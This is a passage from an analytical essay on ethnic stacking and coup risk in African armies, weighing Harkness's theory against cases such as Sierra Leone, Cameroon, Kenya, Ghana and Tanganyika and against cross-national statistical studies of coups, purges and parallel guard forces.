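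According to Dongmo's *La surveillance, un instrument d'évitement de l'intrusion militaire dans le champ politique*, Cameroon's only coup attempt came in April 1984, after Ahidjo had left office. Dongmo attributes much of the army's obedience to surveillance, which is a serious alternative to Harkness's explanation. Ahidjo ran a police state, and officers who know they are being watched may behave just as contented officers do.

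### Biya and the palace guard

Ahidjo handed the presidency to his prime minister, Paul Biya, in November 1982. Biya was a southerner, so the officer corps no longer matched the president's background. The two men soon fell out, and in February 1984 a court convicted Ahidjo in his absence of plotting against Biya.

On 5 April Biya ordered northern soldiers transferred out of the Republican Guard, which protected the presidential palace. Guardsmen revolted the next day. Talking Drums' *After Cameroon's weekend nightmare* (1984), a magazine report published ten days later, linked the revolt to the transfer order. It also carried a government statement that the fighting never spread beyond the capital and that the army now controlled the palace, the airport and the national radio station.

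The timing fits the theory very well, because the guards were armed and close to the president, and the transfer would end both advantages. But they may have been considering a coup before the order. SenePlus' *Le jour où Paul Biya a frôlé la chute* (2024), a summary of an article in the magazine Jeune Afrique, reports that Biya had been suspicious for some days. If his suspicions were correct, he may have ordered the transfer to break up an existing plot, and the plotters may then have brought it forward. In that case, the transfer would explain why they struck on 6 April, but not why they wanted to overthrow him.

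After Ahidjo had led the government for 24 years, enough soldiers fought for a southern president to defeat the northern guards' revolt. Either many officers in Ahidjo's "northern" corps were not northerners, or many northerners chose not to join the revolt. If the corps was more mixed than Harkness's description suggests, Ahidjo's policy was less like Margai's, and the comparison is weaker.

### What the comparison can isolate

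The two countries differed in several ways that might affect the risk of a coup.

| | Sierra Leone under Albert Margai | Cameroon under Ahidjo |
|---|---|---|
| Officers at the start | Mixed, 26% Mende | Very few |
| Change in the officer corps | Mende share doubled, mostly within a year | Northern corps built up over two decades |
| Foreign troops protecting the ruler | None | French |
| Could the ruler lose an election? | Yes, and he did | Not once he had imposed a single party |
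| War inside the country | None | Against the UPC, until 1971 |
| Coups or coup attempts | Two in March 1967 | None |

If Ahidjo really did stack the officer corps, Cameroon shows that ethnic stacking does not always provoke a coup. One counterexample is enough to establish this, whatever else was different about Cameroon, but it is much harder to show that Ahidjo was safe *because* he had no established officers to displace.

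The election is the most obvious rival explanation for the coup in Sierra Leone. Lansana acted as power was passing to the opposition, a transfer that could not have happened in Cameroon, where the opposition had no legal way to win. If Margai had left the army alone and still lost the election, a loyal commander might have intervened anyway. Margai's policy may have made this more likely by putting an ally in command, but that differs from officers staging a coup because they expect to be replaced.

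French protection is nearly as hard to rule out. In February 1964 the army of Gabon, Cameroon's southern neighbour, overthrew its president, and French paratroops put him back in office. Officers in Cameroon could reasonably have expected the same. But ties to France did not protect every ruler. Japhet reprints a list of coups covering fifteen countries France had governed south of the Sahara. Nine had at least one successful coup by 1975, and Dahomey had six. Ahidjo's position was unusual because French forces were fighting on his side inside the country. Stevens also survived a restacking with Guinean soldiers protecting him, which suggests that foreign troops matter.

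The war against the UPC probably helped Ahidjo too. It gave his officers an enemy other than the government, and it gave him a reason to build up the police. But the effects of the war, French protection and the lack of established officers are hard to separate, because the war kept French forces in the country and France was training the new army during it. With only two countries to compare, we cannot tell how much each mattered. Mocheregwa, who otherwise admires Harkness's book, thinks it has too few case studies and regrets that it does not treat Uganda in the same depth.

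Comparing each country with itself at different times removes some of these problems, since its colonial history stays the same. Sierra Leone had no coup in its first five years of independence, when its officer corps was mixed and Margai had not yet taken over recruitment. The arrests and the coups came within about a year after he did. Cameroon had no coup attempt while the president and his favoured officers were both northerners, and had one seventeen months after a southerner became president. In both countries, a coup or coup attempt came soon after a ruler began to sideline officers or guards from other groups, as the theory predicts.

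But both countries also had disputes over who should govern. In Sierra Leone, Margai and Stevens each claimed to have won an election, and in Cameroon, Ahidjo and Biya were struggling for control of the state. Such disputes can divide an army whatever its ethnic make-up, and they also give a ruler a reason to start replacing its officers.

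## Counting coups across Africa in the twenty years after independence

Sierra Leone and Cameroon differed in too many ways for a comparison of the two to show why only one had coups in the 1960s. Comparing several dozen countries is more likely to show the cause, because disputed elections and other local events should occur in countries of every kind. Political scientists have counted African coups since the early 1970s, but they long disagreed about whether ethnicity was related to them, partly because they measured the ethnic make-up of whole populations, and did so in different ways.

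### What the early studies measured

Jackman (1978), in *The Predictability of Coups d'etat*, scored 30 African countries on coups from 1960 to 1975. A successful coup earned five points, a failed one three, and a plot announced by the government one. The plot that Albert Margai announced in 1967 would have added a point to Sierra Leone's score even if he had invented it. Scores ranged from zero to 46, with Dahomey the highest. Jackman measured ethnicity by the share of the population that belonged to the largest ethnic group.

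This share predicted the scores only weakly when Jackman used it as a plain percentage. He then compared countries whose largest group reached 44 per cent with the rest. After allowing for literacy and the size of the non-farming workforce, those countries scored nearly 12 points higher, which is more than two successful coups would add to a score. Jackman therefore linked higher scores to the dominance of one group, and he rejected the common view that ethnic diversity itself was destabilising.

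Jackman chose the 44 per cent line because it fitted the data best, and a line chosen that way usually makes a relationship look stronger than it is. His final model also estimated eight quantities from only 29 countries, which makes a close fit easier to get. In that model, the effect of a dominant group depended on party politics. Where turnout before independence had been low, a dominant group added about 12 points if the winning party had taken half the vote, and practically nothing if it had taken nine-tenths.

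Kposowa and Jenkins (1993), in *The Structural Sources of Military Coups in Postcolonial Africa, 1957-1984*, instead traced coups mainly to "ethnic antagonisms" and to strong armies with divided officer corps. *How to prevent military coups*, a short news report on the two sociologists' research, places the greatest danger in countries with powerful armies and a few strong, competing ethnic groups. Jackman would therefore see more danger than they would in a country with one group of 60 per cent and a dozen tiny ones. Their finding about divided officers comes closer to Harkness's theory. But officers can split over rank, schooling or politics, as Nigeria's did, and we cannot tell from a split which group the president means to promote.

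Bangura (2006), in *Overstating the Connection between Ethnicity and Military Coups d'Etat in Africa*, averaged seven correlations from earlier studies and got 0.03, or almost no correlation. However, two of the seven, both −0.76, come from studies that measured *political* pluralism, such as the number of parties and the degree of democracy. The other five average 0.35, a medium-sized correlation on Bangura's scale.

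Even the corrected average is hard to interpret because it combines opposite findings. Jackman's measure falls as a country becomes more diverse, while an index that Donald Morrison and Hugh Stevenson used in the early 1970s rises, yet both have positive correlations in Bangura's list.

The argument over methods continued through the 1980s. Jackman, O'Kane and colleagues (1986) debated it in *Explaining African Coups d'Etat* and left much of it unresolved. Collier and Hoeffler (2005) concluded in *Coup Traps* that much the same economic conditions led to coups and civil wars, while political repression and economic inequality had no significant influence.

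Harkness could not have tested her argument with measures of a country's population, because a population's make-up hardly changes in a decade and so cannot reflect a ruler's decision to change the army.

### Four kinds of country

In her 2016 article, Harkness instead classified 43 African countries by whether the ruler tried to build an army on ethnic loyalty or recruited and promoted inclusively, and by whether the officer corps he inherited was matched or unmatched. She used published histories and archives in Africa, Europe and the United States. She then counted the coup attempts, failed and successful, in each country's first twenty years of independence. This gave every country the same time in which to have a coup, whereas Jackman's count stopped in 1975 however recently a country had become independent.

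The two questions sort the countries into four groups, with these average numbers of coup attempts:

| Ruler's choice | Matched officer corps | Unmatched officer corps |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive army | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| Ethnic army | 0.91 | 3.91 |

Coup attempts came about every five years in countries where the ruler set out to remake an existing officer corps along ethnic lines, compared with about every nineteen years where the ruler inherited a similar corps but recruited across ethnic groups.

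Countries with ethnic armies and matched officers averaged only 0.41 more coup attempts than the safest group, which suggests that ethnic favouritism alone was not enough to cause many coups. Countries with only an unmatched corps averaged 0.57 more. If these two increases simply added together, countries with both dangers would have averaged about 1.5 attempts. They averaged more than twice that, a jump that Harkness's theory predicts.

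### From averages to a statistical model

Raw averages can mislead if the countries in one group differ in other ways that affect coups, so Harkness also used a negative binomial model, a regression for counts of events. In the simplest model for counts, the Poisson, events happen independently and at a steady rate. Under that model, if countries averaged one coup attempt each, 37 per cent of them would have none and fewer than one in fifty would have four or more.

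Coups do not follow that pattern, because coup traps leave a few countries with many coups while others have none. The negative binomial model allows for this extra spread, so it generally requires stronger evidence to conclude that two groups differ.

The model's coefficients are on a logarithmic scale. To turn one into a ratio, we raise *e* (about 2.718) to the power of the coefficient. A coefficient of 1.87, for instance, means 6.5 times as many expected attempts, since *e* to the power 1.87 is 6.5. The ratios for the restacking group are:

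| Restacking group compared with | Ratio of the raw averages | Ratio from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive army, matched corps | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Ethnic army, matched corps | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Inclusive army, unmatched corps | 3.7 | 3.2 |

A model with only the four groups would reproduce the raw ratios exactly. Two of the actual model's ratios are somewhat lower than the raw ones, which suggests that other differences between the countries explain a small part of the gap.

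In the *Statistical Tests* chapter of *When Soldiers Rebel*, Harkness (2018) sums up the result as "nearly four times as many coup attempts as others". The raw averages show where a figure of about four comes from, since 3.91 is 4.3 times 0.91 and 3.7 times 1.07. The joint average of the three other groups depends on how many countries are in each, but it cannot exceed 1.07, so the overall ratio in the 2016 figures is at least 3.7.

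These ratios compare numbers of attempts, so they do not mean that a restacking country was four times as likely to have at least one coup. Two groups of countries could be equally likely to have a first coup and still have very different averages if coups in one group kept leading to more coups.

### How much twelve countries can show

The restacking group contains only twelve countries, with about 47 coup attempts between them (an average of 3.91), so one badly counted country could shift the result. Harkness counts at least seven attempts by Amin's opponents in Uganda, while two other lists count only two. If Uganda is one of the twelve and the lower count is right, the total falls to 42 and the average to 3.5. That is still more than three times the average for inclusive rulers with unmatched officers.

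The comparison is missing ten cases. If the ruler restacked the army in all ten and no coup attempt followed, which would be an odd coincidence, the restacking group would have 47 attempts in 22 countries. Its average would be 2.1, still about twice the next highest. Missing countries that had many coups under inclusive rulers would weaken the finding more, because they would raise the averages of the other groups.

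The coding is a more serious problem. To decide whether a ruler "tried to build an ethnic army", a researcher has to read histories and make a judgement, and historians have written far more about why coups happened than about why they did not. For a country with four coups, there will be plenty of accounts of favouritism in the army, some of which began as the plotters' own excuses. A country with fewer coups may have had just as much favouritism that nobody thought worth recording. If so, some countries would be placed in the restacking group partly because they had coups.

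Archives reduce this risk for the officer corps, because colonial lists of commissioned officers were made before the coups. They help less with a ruler's intentions. Nigeria's quota for northern cadets, for example, could be classed as ethnic stacking or as an attempt to correct an imbalance, and that choice determines whether Nigeria's coups raise the average for cases of stacking or for the other cases.

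French protection complicates the larger sample, as it did the comparison of Sierra Leone with Cameroon. The countries that count as matched because they did not yet have an officer corps were mainly former French colonies, where French troops might also rescue a ruler. French protection could therefore explain some of the matched countries' safety, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, since most former French colonies south of the Sahara had successful coups anyway.

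The largest gap is that a twenty-year total cannot show whether the attempts came during the transition period, which is what Harkness's theory is about. A country with four attempts could have had any of three histories. Officers trying to stop a purge might have made all four. Threatened officers might have made the first, and a coup trap produced the other three. Or excluded groups might have made all four, years after the ruler had finished building his ethnic army. Each history would add the same number to the average, but only the first would fully fit the theory.

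Coups could even come before a ruler's ethnic changes to the army, as in Sierra Leone, where Siaka Stevens remade the army after the coups of 1967 and 1968. A better test would measure the time from when each ruler began changing the officer corps to the first coup attempt against him. This would exclude later coups that earlier ones helped cause, and it would show whether the risk of a coup rose after the policy began.

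### Did the rulers already expect trouble?

Harkness found that ethnic violence before independence did not explain which rulers chose ethnic armies. This matters because ethnic conflict might have caused both the restacking and the coups. A ruler whose country's ethnic groups were already killing one another would have good reason to want soldiers of his own group, and the country might have had coups whatever he did with the army.

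This makes the most obvious version of the objection less likely. But in a sample of this size only a strong link would show up reliably, so not finding one is weak evidence that none exists. Violence is also a crude measure of what a ruler feared. Margai faced no ethnic war, and a politician can have good reasons to distrust his officers before any violence breaks out.

A ruler's fear of his own officers matters most here. He may start to replace them because he already suspects a plot, as Paul Biya may have done in Cameroon in 1984. Restacking would then appear in the data before the coup and seem to have caused it, although the plot came first. No measure of violence among civilians can rule this out.

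Sudduth's model of purges suggests the opposite bias. If rulers mostly restacked the armies that looked safe, Harkness's ratios would be too low. The twenty-year totals don't show which bias is larger.

### What newer data add

Harkness (2022) has since collected much more detailed information in *The Ethnic Stacking in Africa Dataset*, which covers every African country from independence to 2018 and 95.7 per cent of their leaders. By her count, just under a third of those leaders stacked their security forces.

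*Ethnic stacking keeps dictators in power* (University of St Andrews, 2021) reports that leaders who stacked only the regular military ruled for an average of 111 months, compared with 71.5 months for those who did no stacking. Leaders who personally controlled a paramilitary unit of their co-ethnics averaged 148 months.

These figures seem to contradict the earlier result, but both can be true if an ethnic army protects a ruler once he has it but is dangerous to build. That distinction would also reconcile two statements by Harkness that can seem contradictory. In ADF, a magazine that US Africa Command publishes, *Scholars Look to Ethnicity to Understand Niger Coup* (2023) quotes her as writing that ethnic stacking "decreases coup risk", while *Ethnic Stacking Fuels Coups* (2020) quotes her as saying that the process of building ethnic armies probably provokes resistance from other officers,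 "thereby destabilizing governments, at least in the short term".

The lengths of rule do not prove that stacking keeps leaders in power, however. Stacking an army takes time, so a president whom soldiers overthrow after eighteen months may leave little trace of having tried. Long rule could then lead to recorded stacking as well as result from it. The dataset also shows almost no stacking in consolidated democracies, where leaders often leave because they lose an election or reach a term limit. Their departures lower the average length of rule for leaders who did not stack, for reasons unrelated to the army.

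One comparison in the data avoids the first of these problems. Leaders who manipulated only the highest ranks ruled for 132 months on average, those who stacked the whole officer corps for 111, and those who also stacked the ordinary soldiers for 97. Stacking the ordinary soldiers should take longest, so if leaders stacked more only because they ruled longer, the order would be reversed. The figures are consistent with the idea that replacing more people provokes more resistance, but they are also consistent with the most insecure rulers having stacked more of their armies.

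Houle and Bodea (2017), in *Ethnic inequality and coups in sub-Saharan Africa*, asked which ethnic groups stage coups rather than which countries have them. They followed 141 groups in 32 countries from 1960 to 2005. Groups much richer or poorer than the others were more likely to stage a coup, but only if wealth within the group was fairly equal. They argue that members of such a group want the same things from politics, so plotters can count on support from more of their co-ethnics.

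This theory is about who will join a plot, and it could be right alongside Harkness's theory of when officers start one. It explains little about timing, because gaps in wealth between groups change slowly. Houle and Bodea also measured inequality using the Demographic and Health Surveys, which began in the mid-1980s, and the Afrobarometer, which began in 1999, so for the coups of the 1960s they have to assume that inequality had not changed much since.

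Beth Rabinowitz's work offers a rival explanation and some data that might help test Harkness's. *Rethinking Coup Risk* argues that rulers who courted city dwellers were more exposed to coups than those who allied with established rural elites. A ruler who shared power with rural elites might well have recruited soldiers from their districts too. In that case, these political alliances could partly explain why Harkness finds that inclusive rulers were safer from coups.

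The dataset behind that study, described in Rabinowitz's *Replication Data for Rethinking Coup Risk*, records which ethnic groups in 25 countries the colonial powers favoured for schooling, the ranks and the officer corps. It describes the groups' position late in the colonial period, so events after independence are less likely to have influenced the coding. But its reference point is the end of the Second World War, when most of the colonial armies had hardly any African officers.

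Counting only coups also leaves out much of the unrest in armies, such as the East African mutinies of January 1964. Schiel, Powell and Faulkner (2022) collected data on African mutinies from 1950 to 2018 and found that most countries had had them. Mutinies seldom turned into coups, but coups became more likely after them. Some of the countries with low averages in Harkness's table may therefore have had restless armies that stopped short of seizing power.

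Yekple and Mitkov (2026), in *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups*, cite Powell and Thyne's updated data, which show eleven coups in Africa between 2020 and 2025 and 111 successful ones since 1950. They argue that crowds often welcomed the soldiers because people wanted to be rid of bad leaders. Harkness's stacking dataset ends in 2018, so it cannot show whether fear of replacement played any part in the eleven coups since 2020.

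## Later changes of ruler, purges and new guard forces

Twenty-year coup totals give little information about timing. Timing is easier to study around a handover from one president to the next, because the handover has a date. If the old president filled the army with his own ethnic group and the new one belongs to another, the officers know from that day that they have lost their protector.

### Inheriting another group's army

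Harkness's 2016 article also covers constitutional transfers of power in Africa between 1950 and 2007, and records whether anyone attempted a coup within four years of each transfer. In 20 cases, the new ruler inherited an army stacked with members of another ethnic group. Coup attempts followed 15 of these transfers, or 75 per cent.

In the other 49 transfers, either nobody had stacked the army or the new ruler came from the group that dominated it. Coup attempts followed only seven of these (14 per cent). Harkness divides them into three groups, with attempts after none of the 15 transfers in the first, two of the 12 in the second (16.7 per cent) and five of the 22 in the third (22.7 per cent).

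New rulers may be vulnerable whatever their ethnicity. *The Myth of Coup-proofing* finds that plotters in the Middle East and North Africa between 1950 and 2013 tended to strike either right after a change of ruler or when a ruler had stayed long enough to become a lame duck. But the vulnerability of new rulers cannot explain why one group of Harkness's cases had so many more coup attempts, because all of her cases involve a change of ruler. A change in the ruler's ethnicity alone cannot explain it either, because transfers to a different ethnic group where the army was not stacked belong to one of the three groups with lower rates of attempts, none above 23 per cent.

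These figures are better evidence about timing than the twenty-year totals, but they do not show what each new ruler did to the army. Officers may have rebelled because the new ruler had begun to purge them, because they expected him to, or because they wanted a member of their own group back in the presidency. Only the first two reasons fit Harkness's theory. Some presidents also presumably chose successors from their own group because they knew the army would accept nobody else. Those transfers would look safe in the data even though the army was dangerous.

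### The estimates of 66 and 89 per cent

Harkness's logit models put the risk for a ruler who inherits another group's army at between 66 and 89 per cent. A model with only the four groups in it would give the raw figure of 75 per cent, or 15 cases out of 20, so the higher and lower estimates depend on what else each model includes. The range is not surprising for a group of 20, since even without any adjustments a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 51 to 91 per cent.

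The group with no coup attempts causes a separate problem, because its odds are zero and a logit model uses the logarithm of the odds, which is then minus infinity. The model has no finite best estimate of how much riskier the other groups are than this one. A researcher can merge this group with another, drop it, or use a method that in effect adds a fraction of a coup attempt to it, and each choice gives a different answer.

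The comparison is sensitive to small changes in the data. If one of the 15 quiet transfers had led to an attempt, the odds in the most dangerous group would have been 42 times as high as in this group. With two attempts, they would have been 19.5 times as high. The true risk in this group also may not have been zero. If it had been 18 per cent, all 15 transfers would still have passed without an attempt about one time in twenty.

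The raw counts are more robust. If five of the 15 attempts in the most dangerous group belonged in the others, perhaps because historians had exaggerated how far the army was stacked, the rates would be 67 per cent in that group and 22 per cent in the others, still a threefold difference.

### Kenya in 1982

When Jomo Kenyatta died in August 1978, his vice-president, Daniel arap Moi, a Kalenjin, succeeded him. Harkness writes that Kenyatta had recruited a new air force and paramilitary units from his fellow Kikuyu to counterbalance the army, and had then rebuilt the army's officer corps almost entirely from Kikuyu. Moi set out to undo this, starting with a purge of the high command.

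In Harkness's account, Luo and Kikuyu junior officers seized Nairobi airport, the Voice of Kenya radio station and other public buildings on 1 August 1982. Loyal army units defeated them within hours. Moi kept replacing Kenyatta's appointees with Kalenjin, and the new Kalenjin security officers later helped him intimidate the opposition at elections.

The order of events fits the theory, since Moi started the purge before the coup attempt. The rebels fit it less well. Kenyatta had favoured the Kikuyu, so the Luo rebels were not defending privileges he had given them. The rebels' leader, Hezekiah Ochuka, was a Luo and a senior private in the air force, not an officer.

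The army's loyalty is also odd. If almost all its officers were Kikuyu who expected Moi to remove them, they had good reason to join the coup or at least stand aside. Perhaps Kenyatta had stacked the army with Kikuyu less thoroughly than Harkness suggests. Only seven of its 81 African officers were Kikuyu in 1963, and men commissioned before independence held most of the top commands until the end of the century. The defeat of Cameroon's northern guardsmen in 1984 raises a similar doubt about how completely the old president had filled the army with northerners.

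Kenya also shows how much the results can depend on the counting rules. The attempt came about three weeks before the end of Moi's fourth year, so a three-year limit would have left it out. It also fell within Kenya's first twenty years of independence, so it can count in both of Harkness's tests, as a result of Kenyatta's decision to build an ethnic army and as a result of Moi's inheriting one. Because of this overlap, the tests support each other less than they would if they used entirely separate sets of coups.

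Mwai Kibaki, a Kikuyu who won the presidency in December 2002, replaced Moi's appointees with Kikuyu in turn. No coup attempt followed, so inheriting a rival's army does not always lead to one. Kibaki had won a competitive election by a wide margin, which may have made a coup harder to justify.

### Why rulers purge when they look safe

Few dictators who come to power without a coup purge their officers immediately. Sudduth collected news reports on purges by 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003. Sudduth counted a purge when a ruler dismissed, demoted or replaced officers or security ministers who were popular rivals, critics of his policies or suspected plotters, but not when he dismissed them for incompetence. Rulers carried out such purges in 320 of the 3,200 years of rule in the data.

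Rulers who had taken power in a coup were less likely than other dictators to lose it to another coup in roughly their first three years, and more likely to purge officers in roughly their first six years. Sudduth argues that a successful coup shows everyone how many armed men support the new ruler, so officers who might otherwise oppose him expect a counter-coup to fail and do not join one. This effect fades because after a few years nobody can assume that the same men still support him. Dictators who had come to power in other ways faced their greatest danger at the start, which was also when they purged least.

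Gaafar Nimeiry seized power in Sudan in 1969 and soon dismissed three of the officers who had helped him. One of them, Major Hashem al-Atta, organised a coup in 1971. It failed because other officers refused to join him, and Nimeiry had its leaders executed.

Sudduth also compared each country's coup risk with its own usual level. Purges were more likely in years when the predicted chance of a successful coup fell below that level, and rulers then tended to remove more senior officers. The statistical model behind this prediction uses factors such as economic growth, military spending and the ruler's time in office. It does not include the officers' ethnicity, so it could miss the danger that most concerns Harkness.

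Sudduth excluded purges of officers who had fought against the coup, since new rulers may simply have been punishing them for resisting. The result also held after excluding officers connected to the previous government. Many of the purges in the data therefore removed the new ruler's own former allies.

These findings are about coups that succeed. A ruler can be hard to overthrow and still face many attempts, as Amin did. Officers who are certain that a purge will end their careers or their lives may attempt a coup even if it is likely to fail.

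If rulers mostly purge when it looks safe, simply comparing purged armies with unpurged ones can make purges look harmless or even protective. Imagine 100 armies, half with weak officers and half with strong ones. A purge triples the risk of a coup attempt, from 2 to 6 per cent where the officers are weak and from 20 to 60 per cent where they are strong. Knowing this, rulers purge 40 of the armies with weak officers and only five of those with strong ones.

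| | Weak officers | Strong officers | All armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purged | 40 armies, 6% risk | 5 armies, 60% risk | 45 armies, 12% risk |
| Left alone | 10 armies, 2% risk | 45 armies, 20% risk | 55 armies, 17% risk |

A researcher who saw only the last column would conclude that purges made coups less likely. To find the true effect, the researcher would need to know how strong the ruler thought the officers were beforehand, and rulers rarely record that.

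Harkness's figures on transfers of power suffer less from this problem because they group rulers by the army they inherited, not by what they did to it. A new president inherits his predecessor's officers whether or not he can remove them. The 75 per cent figure therefore includes any presidents who thought a purge too risky and left the army alone.

### Building a second force

A ruler who is afraid to remove his officers can build a parallel force to balance them. *6+1 Questions* (De Bruin 2021) summarises a study of security forces in 110 countries over fifty years, which found that coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who had parallel forces. But *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) found that these rulers did not face fewer attempts, and that creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year.

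Parallel forces could stop a coup by fighting back, or because plotters struggle to coordinate with commanders they rarely meet. De Bruin examined 16 coup attempts, 12 of which failed, and found much more evidence of fighting back. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, the guards might resist because plotters cannot credibly promise to keep a force that the old ruler built against the army, so its members expect to lose their positions if the coup succeeds. Fear of replacement can therefore protect or endanger a ruler, depending on which soldiers feel it.

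If one armed force resists another's coup, the fighting may start a civil war. De Bruin compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that turned into a civil war.

The effect also seems to depend on the type of force. New popular militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. Each type has fewer cases than the full set, so the guards may still have had an effect too small to detect.

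Other researchers disagree about whether parallel forces deter coup attempts. *Coup-proofing* reviews several studies, including Jonathan Powell's, which found that countries with paramilitary forces had fewer attempts and that fewer of those attempts succeeded. Tobias Böhmelt and Ulrich Pilster found a turning point at two equally strong military organisations, beyond which coups became more likely. Jerg Gutmann, who reviewed De Bruin's book for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), was unimpressed by parallel forces' ability to prevent coups.

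Part of the disagreement may come from timing. Powell's measure counts existing forces, many of which may be decades old, while De Bruin's result for the following year is about new ones. An established guard could discourage officers even if building it had once provoked them. This would fit the idea of a transition period but would not fully resolve the disagreement, because De Bruin finds no overall deterrent effect from existing forces.

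It is also unclear whether new forces cause coup attempts. A ruler who hears rumours of a plot may build a guard, and the plotters may then carry out the coup they had already planned. De Bruin acknowledges that the data cannot rule this out. Kyzym (2025), in *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, found that dictators were moderately more likely to expand their parallel forces after a failed coup.

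That finding could mean De Bruin's estimate is too high or too low. A failed coup may leave the army temporarily weak, as Sudduth argues, which would make the period afterward a relatively safe time to build a new force. But a failed coup also shows that some soldiers are willing to rebel, and another attempt might have followed even without a new force. Obote expanded his special units during the same years that he survived assassination attempts, so it is hard to say how much the units provoked the 1971 coup.

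### Nkrumah's guard regiment

The President's Own Guard Regiment in Ghana is one of De Bruin's main examples of a force that failed to protect its ruler. It began in 1960 as a ceremonial unit for soldiers no longer fit for field service. Kwame Nkrumah enlarged it after attempts on his life, and in 1965 he moved it from the army's chain of command to his own direct command. That July he dismissed the chief of defence staff, Joseph Ankrah, without an official explanation.

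The army overthrew Nkrumah on 24 February 1966, while he was travelling to China. Keesing's Record of World Events' *Initial Measures of New Regime* (1966) reports that soldiers occupied key points in Accra and attacked Flagstaff House, the president's fortified residence, where he had about 200 guards. Many surrendered by eleven that morning, but others held out until the next day. Between ten and twenty guards and seven army soldiers died.

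Albert Ocran, one of the coup's leaders, said two brigades totalling 3,000 men had carried it out. Baynham, in *Armed Forces and Intervention in Tropical Africa*, puts the number at 500, as does Ruth First. Ocran may have counted every man in the two brigades, including many who did not fight. By either count, the attackers easily outnumbered the guards at Flagstaff House.

*The first Ghana coup, 1966* quotes First's view that the army acted "largely if not entirely to protect itself" from the guard regiment. Dowse, in *Military and Police Rule*, also gives fear a large role. The army was neither badly paid nor badly equipped by African standards. But the plotters worried that the regiment, which Nkrumah had built up with Russian help, would replace regular units in his favour. They also resented his interference.

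Baynham instead classes the events of 1966 as a "reform" coup by officers who objected to a corrupt and repressive government. The officers also had economic reasons to object. Ghana's foreign reserves had fallen from about £240 million in 1957 to £12 million at the end of 1965, and the coup's leaders said the cost of living had risen by 56 per cent. Crowds celebrated Nkrumah's fall and pulled down his statue.

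*The first Ghana coup, 1966* argues that the coup's leaders acted partly out of self-interest and partly in the national interest, but leans towards the latter because the new rulers soon made plans to restore civilian government. Those plans are weak evidence of their motives, because officers who had acted to save their careers would also have wanted public support, and promising elections was a good way to get it. Three days after the coup, three of its leaders were promoted, and Colonel Emmanuel Kotoka went straight to major-general.

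The guard regiment probably helped turn a general dislike of Nkrumah into a coup. Ankrah said the idea had been "in mind" for a long time but the plotters decided to act only three weeks beforehand, which would put the decision within about a year after the regiment left army command. But the timing does not show how much the regiment mattered compared with Ghana's worsening finances, and De Bruin's wider data show no significant effect from presidential guards in general.

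Ghana offers little support for the ethnic part of Harkness's argument. Baynham describes lasting tension between Ashanti and Ewe in Ghanaian civil-military relations, but First and Dowse describe a danger from a rival organisation. Soldiers can evidently fear being replaced by another force even when ethnicity does not decide who belongs to it.

### Coups since 2020

The Egmont Institute's *Security Force Assistance, Social Networks, Coups, and the Re-Ordering of Power Relations* counts sixteen coup attempts in Africa between 2020 and 2024, nine of which succeeded. Several came from the force closest to the president. GhanaWeb's *The 64 Infantry Battalion* lists Guinea, Niger and Gabon as countries where the head of the presidential guard took over, although Guinea's coup leader, Mamady Doumbouya, actually commanded a special forces unit. Gabon's new ruler, Brice Oligui Nguema, had protected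 President Ali Bongo since 2019.

Niger comes closest to the pattern of soldiers striking before they are replaced. In July 2023 the head of the presidential guard, Abdourahamane Tchiani, detained President Mohamed Bazoum, who was reportedly about to dismiss him. The threat to his job may explain why Tchiani acted that week, but it does not by itself show that Bazoum was trying to change the army's ethnic make-up.

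Soldiers took power twice more in 2025, bringing the total since 2020 to eleven coups by Yekple and Mitkov's count. In Madagascar in October, an army unit sided with protesters after weeks of demonstrations that began over water and power cuts. In Guinea-Bissau in November, officers seized power the day before election results were expected. In December, soldiers in Benin attempted a coup and failed. They complained about worsening security in the north and the treatment of soldiers who had died there.

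Replacing one ethnic group's officers with another's was not prominent in the public explanations for any of these three events, but it may still have played a part. The evidence for Uganda and Sierra Leone came largely from promotion records, memoirs and a commission of inquiry, sources that can take decades to appear.

Recent purges are just as hard to interpret. In August 2025 Mali's military government arrested dozens of soldiers, including two generals, and accused them of plotting against it. The arrests may have stopped a coup, or the government may have used the accusation to remove officers it already distrusted.

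## Governments that rebuilt or balanced their armies and survived

Some governments have replaced much of their army without losing power. In January 1964 Tanganyika (now Tanzania) lost control of almost all its soldiers, sent them home and recruited new ones. Lindemann lists Tanzania, Zambia, Senegal and South Africa among 17 sub-Saharan countries that had avoided a successful coup by 2010. Burundi merged its army with the rebels it had been fighting, and officers did not try to overthrow the president until eleven years later.

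These governments may have survived because they excluded nobody, because the people they excluded could not fight, or because an outside force protected them during the transition. To tell which, we need to know who lost their posts, how quickly, what they got in return and who was guarding the government.

### Tanganyika disarms its army first

Tanganyika became independent in December 1961 with about 2,000 soldiers and three African officers. By the end of 1963 the soldiers were angry about their pay and their British commanders, and were about to rebel, partly because they wanted Africans to replace those commanders. The Spectator (1964) reported that the senior British officer, Brigadier Sholto Douglas, had already given the government a list of Africans to fill every post, including his own. But the government had not yet decided on the plan, and the troops knew nothing about it. They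 had heard about a government circular, quoted by First, which declared that "Africanization is dead".

The mutineers had also seen what looked like an attempt to bring in officers from outside the army when Oscar Kambona, a senior minister, sent 60 members of the ruling party's youth league to Israel for training. *The Tanzanian People's Defense Force* (Thomas 2012) reports that the army disliked these cadets and that its selection board rejected all 60. But the mutineers' demands were about pay, promotion and British officers, so the cadets were probably a minor grievance.

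On the night of 19 January the first battalion locked up its officers and seized key buildings in Dar es Salaam, the capital. President Julius Nyerere went into hiding, and the second battalion soon joined the mutiny. The government promised higher pay and more commissions, and by 22 January the crisis seemed over. Then the soldiers contacted dissident trade unionists, who were planning a general strike for 25 January.

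Nyerere asked Britain for help in the evening, and British marines landed by helicopter at the first battalion's barracks early the next morning. "Asking for help in this way is not something to be proud of," he said, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Tanganyika Embarrassed by Need for British*. The marines fired a rocket into the guardhouse, and most of the soldiers fled or surrendered. Those at the last outpost had given up by 27 January.

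The government sent the ordinary soldiers to national service camps and then to their home districts, where they had to register with local officials. It paid their fares and the wages it owed them. A court martial sentenced eleven ringleaders to between five and fifteen years in prison and acquitted five other men.

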